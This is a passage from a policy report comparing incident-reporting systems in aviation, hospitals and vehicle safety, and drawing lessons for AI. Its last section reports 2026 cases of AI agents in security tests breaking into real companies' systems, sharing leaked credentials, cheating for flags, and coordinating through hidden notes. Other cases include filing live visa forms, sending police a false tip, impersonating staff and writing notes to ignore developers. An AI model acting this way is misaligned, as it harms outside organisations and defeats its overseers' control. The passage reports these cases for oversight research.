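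- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who deliberately flies too low therefore gets no waiver, although the FAA still can't use the pilot's own report as evidence. One who flies too low by mistake has a good reason to file quickly, before knowing whether anyone else noticed.

The FAA set up the programme in 1975 but soon arranged for reports to go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, quotes a statement that the FAA had recognised its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the system. The FAA still funds the system and grants the immunity, and it says nobody has breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

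*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* adds that a regulator may not want to collect reports that make it look bad, which is another reason to use an outside body. For both reasons, a standards institute such as NIST would be a better recipient of voluntary AI reports than an agency that could fine the developers.

### Flight data from rival airlines

Pilots can report only what they notice, but since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from their aircraft through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Seven airlines joined at the start, and more than 220 operators now belong, according to ASIAS. The programme combines their flight-recorder data and employees' voluntary reports with other data, including aircraft positions and weather.

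The airlines agreed to this because of limits on how anyone could use the data. FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) lists the main principles: reporting is voluntary, and the programme de-identifies the data and uses them only for safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an agreement that also bars the parties from using non-public data to measure one contributor's performance or safety. An airline can compare itself with a de-identified norm but can't look up a rival's record. According to ASIAS, its governing board includes aircraft operators, labour groups, manufacturers and government agencies.

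In 2014 the industry adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. Another project analyzed collision warnings at Denver, where aircraft approach parallel runways. It led to a new, slightly angled approach path, though the whole effort took about ten years.

The fatal accident rate had already fallen by 83% by autumn 2007, when ASIAS was only starting, according to the timeline on its website. That improvement must have come from other things, which is a reason for caution about the FAA's statement that people credit the programme with dramatically improving the safety of commercial flight.

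### The collision at Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented the investigators' analysis to Congress as chair of the NTSB. It includes several counts of earlier close encounters around the airport:

| Measure | Period | Average per month |
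|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 1.5 |
| Helicopter on one of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit system told a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 |
| Helicopter on one of the two routes within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
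| Helicopter and airplane within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

There were about 260 encounters of the last kind for each voluntary report. Many were probably routine, since controllers often relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airplanes. Even so, the voluntary reports gave little idea of how often aircraft came close to each other.

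ASIAS already had the data behind the 390 figure but did not actively monitor them, so pooling didn't solve the problem. The airline that operated the jet belonged to ASIAS but couldn't see those data, and the Army didn't take part. Another FAA process automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers looked mostly at whether someone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision. After a near collision in 2013, controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route, but their superiors never adopted the idea.

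The NTSB asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft were involved. Helicopter crews often didn't know that they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit, and one operator changed its procedures after finding out. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI agent may not know that the agent has set off a security alarm at another company. An organization that collects incident reports could tell the company, but only if someone has the job of looking for such cases.

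### Why voluntary counts can't give rates

The number of reports a system receives depends on three things:

reports = exposure × rate of events × share of events reported

To calculate the rate of near misses, an analyst needs to know what share of them staff report, as well as the number of reports and the exposure. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million runs in March and have 200 near misses, of which staff report 10%. In April, after a training session on reporting, the agents have 100 near misses in another million runs, and staff report 40% of them. The number of reports doubles from 20 to 40, although the true rate has halved.

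The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded a fall in voluntary reports from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that the season, safer flying or lower participation in reporting could explain the fall, but the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Report counts also depend on how much flying takes place. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

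The FAA warns that, for such reasons, people should generally not use ASRS reports to determine distributions or trends. Most of the reports are also unverified. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA still considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards, and a single accurate report could have been enough to get the Gipper charts corrected.

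Report counts are more useful when someone can use another source to estimate what share of incidents is reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If that is right, dividing the reported count by 0.91 gives a reasonable estimate of the total. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI near misses.

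### Hospitals and the privilege for safety reports

Hospitals resemble AI developers more than pilots do, because hospitals are organisations that people sue. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a US hospital can send reports and analyses of errors to a *patient safety organisation*, an outside body listed by the federal health department. The material then becomes *patient safety work product*, which neither a malpractice plaintiff nor a body that disciplines doctors can normally demand or use as evidence. The narrow exceptions include criminal cases in which a judge has first examined the material in private.

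The privilege does not cover the patient's medical records, bills or other original records. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows it, but can't normally get the hospital's later analysis of why two drugs had such similar labels. A law for AI could similarly protect the developer's report on what went wrong but not the agent's original logs. Without that exception, a developer could hide the basic evidence by putting it in a safety report.

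The federal government publishes *Common Formats*, standard definitions and questions for reporting events such as falls and medication errors. They have separate categories for incidents (events that reached a patient), near misses, and unsafe conditions. If a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient, that is an incident even if it does no harm, while a mistake the nurse catches at the bedside is a near miss. Hospitals don't have to use the formats. The national database that combines reports from different patient safety organisations published its first figures only in 2019, 14 years after the Act.

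CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues reported that reviewers had found 354 harmful events in the records of 795 patients at three hospitals, while the hospitals' own voluntary reporting systems had found four. The health department's inspector general concluded in 2012 that hospital staff had not reported 86% of events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff had not thought they should report most of those events.

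These studies covered actual harm, which leaves traces in a patient's records. Near misses leave fewer traces, so hospitals probably miss even more of them. Legal privilege can't fix all of this under-reporting, because a nurse who doesn't recognise an event as reportable won't report it, however well the law protects the hospital.

Courts have also made the protection less certain. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after surgery wanted the hospital's report on the event. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover a report that state rules required the hospital to produce. Two years later the same court softened that ruling by letting hospitals keep their safety analyses privileged if they met the state's requirements another way.

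In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court also refused to protect reports that state law required. Florida's voters had given patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors, and the court held that the federal Act did not override that right. Some later decisions have favoured hospitals. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a record can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

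Similar disputes would probably arise over AI, because a developer may have to report some of the same events to a state under a separate law. A privilege for a pool would need to specify how it applies to a document used for both the pool and the state. Injured people also have a good claim to know what happened to them, as Florida's voters recognized, and that is a reason to keep the privilege narrow.

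### Three hundred near misses for each harm?

Advocates of near-miss reporting often say there are about 300 near misses for every harmful event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives "up to 300 times", citing a 2001 review of patient safety. In a 2000 article, Paul Barach and Stephen Small gave a range of 3 to 300 near misses for every adverse event.

The number 300 goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he estimated that in a typical group of 330 workplace accidents, one caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. That is only ten no-injury accidents for each injury of any kind. Heinrich drew on insurance and factory records. The safety consultant Fred Manuele later looked for the original files and couldn't find them, so nobody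 can check the figures.

In 1969, Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, instead estimated 600 near misses for each serious injury. He based this on about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and on interviews about events that had caused no damage.

Such ratios depend heavily on what people count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported events did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. That is between four and five harmless events for each harmful one, but more than 80 harmless events for each case of major harm. At Washington, in a period with one collision, investigators found 348 encounters within 500 feet on the two helicopter routes and almost 12 times as many, 4,067, within 1,000 feet.

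AI adds further problems. There is no settled way to count near misses, so 1,000 blocked attempts by one agent could count as one near miss or 1,000. A better firewall would turn some incidents into near misses, so the ratio of near misses to incidents would rise as the system became safer. A new model can also behave differently from the one it replaced, so a ratio measured last year may no longer apply.

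Anyone who used the figure of 300 to predict harm could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate it. A developer with 30 recorded near misses can't conclude that it is a tenth of the way to a disaster. Near misses can still be valuable if they are common and have the same causes as serious failures, but someone would have to show that both are true for AI.

### Copying aviation for AI

In 2023 Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI based on aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach. Shrishak wanted incentives for developers, designers and deployers to share near misses, so others could learn how someone had prevented a serious incident.

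The main objection is that a pilot reports to ASRS as an individual, while an AI developer would report as a company facing lawsuits. The FAA can promise not to suspend the licence of a pilot who reports a mistake, but no US agency can promise a developer that an injured person won't sue. Developers also worry about customers and competitors. With so few developers, de-identification would protect them less than it protects pilots.

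Aviation does have arrangements for companies. Airlines themselves join ASIAS, and FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) describes a policy of forgoing enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause. This works because the FAA has penalties it can waive. Where AI developers have few safety rules to break, a regulator has few penalties to waive, and waiving them wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The hospital privilege addresses the developers' fear more directly, as would some of the safe harbours proposed for AI.

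Engineers at AI companies could report as individuals instead, but they would have less reason to do so than pilots. A pilot can protect their licence by filing a report. An engineer who sees an agent switch off its monitoring usually has no licence at stake and may have broken no rule, but could lose their job for reporting it outside the company. Labour unions also help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

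A well-designed reporting system can still have low participation. NASA also runs a confidential close-call system for railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 US companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose making reports compulsory for a narrow set of severe AI events and voluntary for less serious ones. This fits the evidence from aviation and hospitals fairly well, because a company has most to lose from reporting a severe event and is least likely to volunteer it. Reporting near misses could stay voluntary at first, provided that nobody uses the number of reports to measure safety, since that would make developers whose staff report more honestly look more dangerous.

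## Vehicle defect and crash reports: what mandatory pools caught and missed

Since 2003, companies that make cars and tyres for the US market have had to regularly report deaths, injuries and possible defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress imposed this requirement after NHTSA failed to act on an insurance company's warning about Firestone tyres. The reports offer a test of whether compulsory pooling reveals a dangerous pattern in time.

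### Twenty-one claims about one tyre

Sam Boyden was a researcher at State Farm, which insured about one in five American cars. Claims staff who noticed something odd could phone his office to ask whether a recall was under way. In June 1998 he received a call about a Firestone ATX tyre that had lost its tread, and in July three more. He searched his earlier records and found 21 such reports in total, including two deaths. Fourteen involved Ford Explorers from the 1991 to 1995 model years. On 22 July he emailed NHTSA about the reports, as he later testified to the U.S. House of Representatives.

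Boyden got no reply. He mentioned the tyres again by phone in the summer of 1999, after ten more reports, and on 2 December, after about 35 more. NHTSA opened an investigation on 2 May 2000, only after KHOU, a Houston television station, broadcast a story about the failures in February. Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres on 9 August, just over two years after Boyden's email. By the end of that month NHTSA had received reports of 88 deaths. It later made an initial decision that some of Firestone's Wilderness AT tyres had a safety defect when fitted to sport utility vehicles.

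Sue Bailey, the new head of NHTSA, told Congress that the early numbers had not justified an investigation. By the end of 1999 Firestone had made about 47 million of the tyres, and NHTSA had received 46 complaints about them in nine years. State Farm's 21 claims covered nearly eight years, and tyres of every kind sometimes fail.

The low rate of one complaint per million tyres was a poor measure of how often the tyres failed, because few drivers who replace a burst tyre think of writing to the government. State Farm insured a fifth of the country's cars, so its 21 claims suggested about 100 nationwide. The true number was probably higher, since its staff didn't have to phone such cases in. Once the story was in the news, complaints to NHTSA rose from 90 in early May to 1,400 by the end of August.

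Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that was suing both Ford and Firestone, called State Farm's 21 claims "almost astronomical". He testified that NHTSA often opened investigations after as few as two complaints. Two deaths and a shared type of failure seem reason enough for a closer look. But the claims couldn't show whether the Explorer was part of the problem. Many of the tyres were on Explorers, so the Explorer's 14 of the 21 claims might have only reflected its share of the tyres. Checking this required knowing how many of the tyres were on each kind of vehicle.

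Firestone had many more claims than State Farm. Ford's chief executive, Jac Nasser, testified that Ford had to ask for the data four times. Ford's staff found the pattern when they sorted the claims by month and plant of manufacture, tyre type and vehicle type. Until then, Nasser said, Ford had seen only occasional lawsuits, from which it could not identify a trend.

Also, no one was clearly responsible for following up Boyden's warning. He and NHTSA shared information on about 150 investigations a year, and most of their calls covered several subjects. State Farm had removed anything that could identify its customers, and Boyden doubted that NHTSA had put the reports in its public database. A pool of AI incidents would also receive reports without names, so it would need staff assigned to follow them up.

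### What manufacturers must report

Congress responded later in 2000 with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall*, the Act strengthened manufacturers' reporting duties, raised civil penalties and added criminal penalties in some circumstances. Before the Act, manufacturers did not have to tell NHTSA about claims, lawsuits or foreign recalls. In 1999, Ford arranged to replace Firestone tyres on Explorers in the Gulf states without informing the agency.

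Manufacturers of vehicles, tyres and child seats now file *early warning reports* every quarter. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes what they contain. A company sends only totals for consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers, and NHTSA can't trace these totals to a particular vehicle or event. The company sends a separate record for every claim of death or injury, and copies of *non-dealer field reports*, in which, for example, one of its own employees describes a fault.

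The company assigns each report to a component or type of event. There are 24 codes for vehicles, including steering, seats, air bags, fires and rollovers. Tyre makers have codes for the tread, the sidewall and the bead, which is the edge that grips the wheel. If Firestone's treads began to fail again, the reports would be counted under the tread code.

The public can see only some of this data. Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of NHTSA, accused the agency in *The Number of Tire Age Recommendations Grows* of breaking a promise to release more. NHTSA's spokesman replied that publishing everything would have "a chilling effect". Under a 2007 rule, NHTSA publishes claims about deaths, injuries and property damage but keeps confidential the counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints and field reports, which cover many of the problems that come before harm.

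Early warning reports have probably caught some defects. Safety Research & Strategies said that two recalls of Bridgestone and Firestone tyres in one year were "allegedly" linked to bad early warning data. NHTSA has said that its defect investigations over about a decade led to 1,889 recalls, but it relied mainly on consumer complaints to find problems, so most of those recalls can't be credited to the early warning reports.

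### One defect, six codes

The best-documented failure of the system involved the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other General Motors cars. A light knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory", which stopped the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* gives a death toll of at least 124.

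NHTSA had been receiving descriptions of the fault since 2003. The Office of Inspector General found that GM and NHTSA's own contractors had filed them under a variety of codes:

| Received | What the document described | Who coded it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine stopped three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and "Exterior Lighting: Headlights: Switch" |
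| March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A service bulletin on keys that turned by accident and cut electrical power | GM | Steering |
| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice switched off several times when a GM employee's knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |
| 2007 | A fatal Cobalt crash in which police suspected that the switch had disabled the air bags | GM | None of the listed components |

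An analyst who looked only at the totals for one code would have missed most of these. GM had no ignition code to choose, because 24 codes have to cover a vehicle that may have over 15,000 components. NHTSA's staff said a company could reasonably report a faulty air bag part inside a seat under air bags, seats or electrical system. NHTSA's analysts made a practice of not advising companies that asked which code to use. Its investigation managers said the resulting totals were of little use.

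A more detailed list would not have been enough, though. NHTSA's separate codes for consumer complaints included one for ignition switches, but its contractors filed the 2003 complaint under headlights.

The defect was also hard to code because its cause and its effect were in different parts of the car. In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst used early warning reports to point out a trend of air bags failing to open in Cobalts, but nobody connected it to the switch. A pool of AI incidents would have the same difficulty unless, like the banks' pool, it recorded what happened and why in separate fields.

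A Wisconsin state trooper did make the connection. While investigating the fatal crash, the trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off while the car was moving. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and stopped the air bags from opening. GM sent the report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed the file, but neither noted the trooper's explanation.

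### Too few people reading

In November 2007 a panel at NHTSA considered whether to investigate the air bags. The proposal linked the problem to 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The panel decided against an investigation and did not record why. One investigator had argued that comparable cars drew complaints at a similar rate. The panel asked for someone to keep watching the issue, but the employee assigned to do so left in 2008 and nobody took over.

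The complaint rate was a poor guide. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles that might have air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked fifteenth for consumer complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the manufacturers' reports.

According to the Office of Inspector General, NHTSA had four people working on early warning data in 2015, and those who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics. The agency hadn't worked out what the results would look like if there were no defects, so it couldn't tell a real trend from random variation. A single employee, working on it only half the day, did the first check of about 330 consumer complaints a day. The employee decided within seconds whether each complaint needed more attention and set about 90% aside.

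NHTSA's staff never read some of the reports they received. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's screening software couldn't open. Over the next year and a half, GM sent 13 field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch, and NHTSA's staff read one of them. They discovered the file format problem only after the recall.

NHTSA also did little to check what manufacturers left out. It had the power to inspect their records but had never used it, and the director of its defects office called the arrangement an "honor system". The office asked manufacturers for the documents behind their totals about 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but about four times a year from 2010 to 2014, because its staff had too much other work.

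One manufacturer left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports to NHTSA. The agency's staff had asked about inconsistencies in the reports in late 2011 or early 2012 but took no action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. A maker of recreational vehicles failed to file required reports for ten years. Some companies avoided using the report code for fires by writing "strange odor" instead of "fire". Insurance regulators would have a better chance of catching such omissions, because statistical agents compare insurers' reports with the insurers' accounts.

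NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, which included checking how manufacturers choose codes, testing which statistical results are significant, and assigning someone to each problem the agency has decided to monitor. The audit did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew, so it doesn't establish how much of the delay was GM's fault. But it does show that mandatory reporting is not enough if the agency can't interpret the reports.

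### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021 NHTSA created a faster reporting system for newer technology through a Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads in the United States. The order covers *automated driving systems*, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and *Level 2* systems, which control steering and speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report even if it has not confirmed the facts and even if someone else caused the crash.

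The current triggers and deadlines appear in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026):

| Type of crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or the crash involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above applies | Five days | No report |
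| Property damage only, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

Like the banks' trigger, these triggers leave companies little room for judgement, because an air bag has either opened or not. They also cover only crashes. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, it rejected collecting reports of near misses because that would give companies more work.

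NHTSA relaxed the order in April 2025, effective in June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation about a complete repeal. The agency instead dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and stopped asking companies for monthly reports when they had no crashes. It estimates that companies now spend about 19,200 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,300.

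The order's future is less secure than that of the early warning reports, which NHTSA's regulations require. Mondaq reported in 2025 that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule that November. In May 2026 the agency was still planning the rule. It asked the White House budget office to reinstate approval to collect the reports for another three years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported mandatory reporting as essential to NHTSA's work. At the time, the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

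### Crashes without miles

Readers can easily miscount the crashes in these data. Under the original rules, a robotaxi's operator, its software developer and the carmaker might all have had to report the same crash. If each later sent an update, the data would contain six reports of one crash. Since the 2025 change, a second company needs to report only if it has different information. NHTSA's charts use the latest version of each company's report, which removes outdated versions but not other companies' reports of the same crash. The agency also found that some companies had classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

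NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details or information that companies claim is confidential. Companies can make this claim for only a few fields, but these include the software version and the written description of the crash. Without them, an outsider often can't tell whether two crashes had the same cause. AI developers would probably want to withhold the equivalent information, the model version and the account of what the model did.

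The largest gap is mileage, which is needed to turn the counts into crash rates. NHTSA declined to collect total mileage in 2026. It said that the order is meant to reveal possible defects and is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

This is a reasonable choice for finding defects, because one well-described crash can justify an investigation. NHTSA says that reports about Level 2 systems have contributed to many investigations. But the agency also publishes the counts, and people will compare them anyway.

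Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. They must report a crash if they hear of it from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. Automated vehicles usually record a crash in detail and send the data to the company, but a manufacturer whose Level 2 cars send back less data may learn of fewer crashes and so appear safer. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors every agent run would report more incidents than one that waits for complaints.

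### Waymo's claims and the human benchmark

The robotaxi company Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with privately owned ones, a kind of comparison that NHTSA's data don't allow. They counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a driver or operator for injury or property damage. Swiss Re supplied claims data for privately owned cars in the areas where Waymo operated, along with estimates of how far those cars had driven.

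The first study by Waymo and Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles without a human driver. Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objected that the human mileage was an estimate that might be inaccurate. If people actually drove 20% further than Swiss Re assumed, their true claim rate would be about 2.7 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be much lower, so a moderate error in the mileage would not reverse the result.

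The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. As *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. Waymo's newer cars could explain part of that difference, so the study also compared them with recent models that had modern driver-assistance features, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

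The injury figure rests on only two Waymo claims, compared with about 26 predicted by the general benchmark. If injury claims follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of Waymo claims is about 0.2 to 7.2. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Either would be a large improvement, but 25 million miles is not enough to distinguish them.

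Claims are also an imperfect measure of crashes. Waymo's cars record what happens around them, which may discourage weak or dishonest claims against the company. That would reduce the number of claims without making the cars safer. Injury claims can take years to arrive or settle. An earlier study, which compared 7.1 million Waymo miles with police-reported crashes, found smaller reductions of 55% in all crashes and 80% in those with injuries.

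Waymo had an interest in the result. It supplied its own claims and mileage, its employees helped write the research, and it publicised the study as "robust evidence" that it had not been responsible for the vast majority of its collisions (Waymo, 2024). Swiss Re's involvement makes the comparison more credible than one based only on Waymo's data, but Swiss Re, unlike a regulator, can't compel Waymo to hand over its records.

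The claims study is also getting old. It covers 25.3 million miles, about an eighth of the 200 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by February 2026, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* still cited its results that June. A new study could estimate the injury rate much more precisely and check whether it has changed as Waymo has expanded. Waymo already publishes its mileage, but researchers would also need its claims records, which it can choose not to share.

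## The 2026 AI agent incidents: what pooled reports could have shown

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered computer systems and websites that their operators had not meant them to access, mostly during tests. The developers had no pooled records, so nobody could say how common this was. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, the public found out only from independent research, developers, breached companies and government testers.

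### What happened

The most serious incident involved an OpenAI security test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, or "flag". The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both limits. During training runs in May, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages, and then reached the internet through it. By 4 July they were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the notes, and the company resumed testing.

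By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They shared login details that users of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for solutions. Most had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but some kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

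OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems while looking for flags in fictional ones. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environment had a connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in.

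The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their AI models had hacked other companies during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported Google's in September.

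Other disclosures described less dramatic behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that an unreleased model had written notes telling its future self to ignore developers' messages. Another model tried to use access keys that other people had exposed, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that bypassed paywalls and submitted real forms, with effects the company considered minimal. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) explains that one of them, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form, filed 20 incomplete applications on the State Department's live website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that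 another Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

The last case in the table comes from Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the firm's agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they returned to the live one twice.

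| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it, and when | Made public | Cause as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | First notes 12 May; break-in from 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, goals adopted from other agents |
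| Anthropic, three break-ins | April to July | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July | Unintended internet connection; later also biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, August | 9 September | Unintended internet connection |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Before August | AISI, by 4 August | 4 August | Model exceeded the test's scope, with internet access deliberately on |
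| OpenAI, six further incidents | From October 2025 | OpenAI, dates not given | 16 September | Weak security controls; models improving faster than expected |
| Anthropic, visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, date not given | 9 October | Practice form failed to load |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | 9 October | Model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages |
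| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | October | Date not given | 13 November | Impossible task, with an instruction never to give up |

The split of the visa forms by month comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic published reports of the first three break-ins six days after finding them, but the earliest dated from April. It took the company about seven months to find the January break-in and about ten weeks to find the police tip. OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. These deadlines won't help with an incident that no employee has flagged.

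The victims often noticed nothing either. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected theirs, and Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October. Neely argues that companies report candidly when they are certain the other party will publish its own account. That may explain why Trajectory and Epoch published on the same day, but it doesn't apply when the other party doesn't know that anything happened.

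### Causes in common

The most common cause is a task that the agent could not complete as set. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the break-in. Some imbalance was inevitable, because agents have little reason to ask for help with tasks they have solved, but this one is very large.

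Models also met obstacles in other incidents. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. In the January case, the model broke in after trying and failing to abort the task. The visa model's practice form failed to load, and Trajectory deliberately set an impossible task. Anthropic calls this response to obstacles "persistence" and says it accounts for most of the actions in its October report. The police tip fits the pattern less well, because nothing in the published account suggests that an obstacle had blocked the model's task.

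A pool could have shown this pattern across companies, but only if its form recorded whether the task was possible. Reports that listed only the result of each event, such as "unauthorised access", would not have shown it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also turned off some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT. A pool would therefore need to record which safeguards were on, or it could mix runs with very different incident rates.

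The agents reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's exploited an unknown software flaw, Anthropic's found an open connection, and AISI deliberately gave its model access. Fixing one of these routes would not close the others, which is another reason to record causes separately from events, as banks do.

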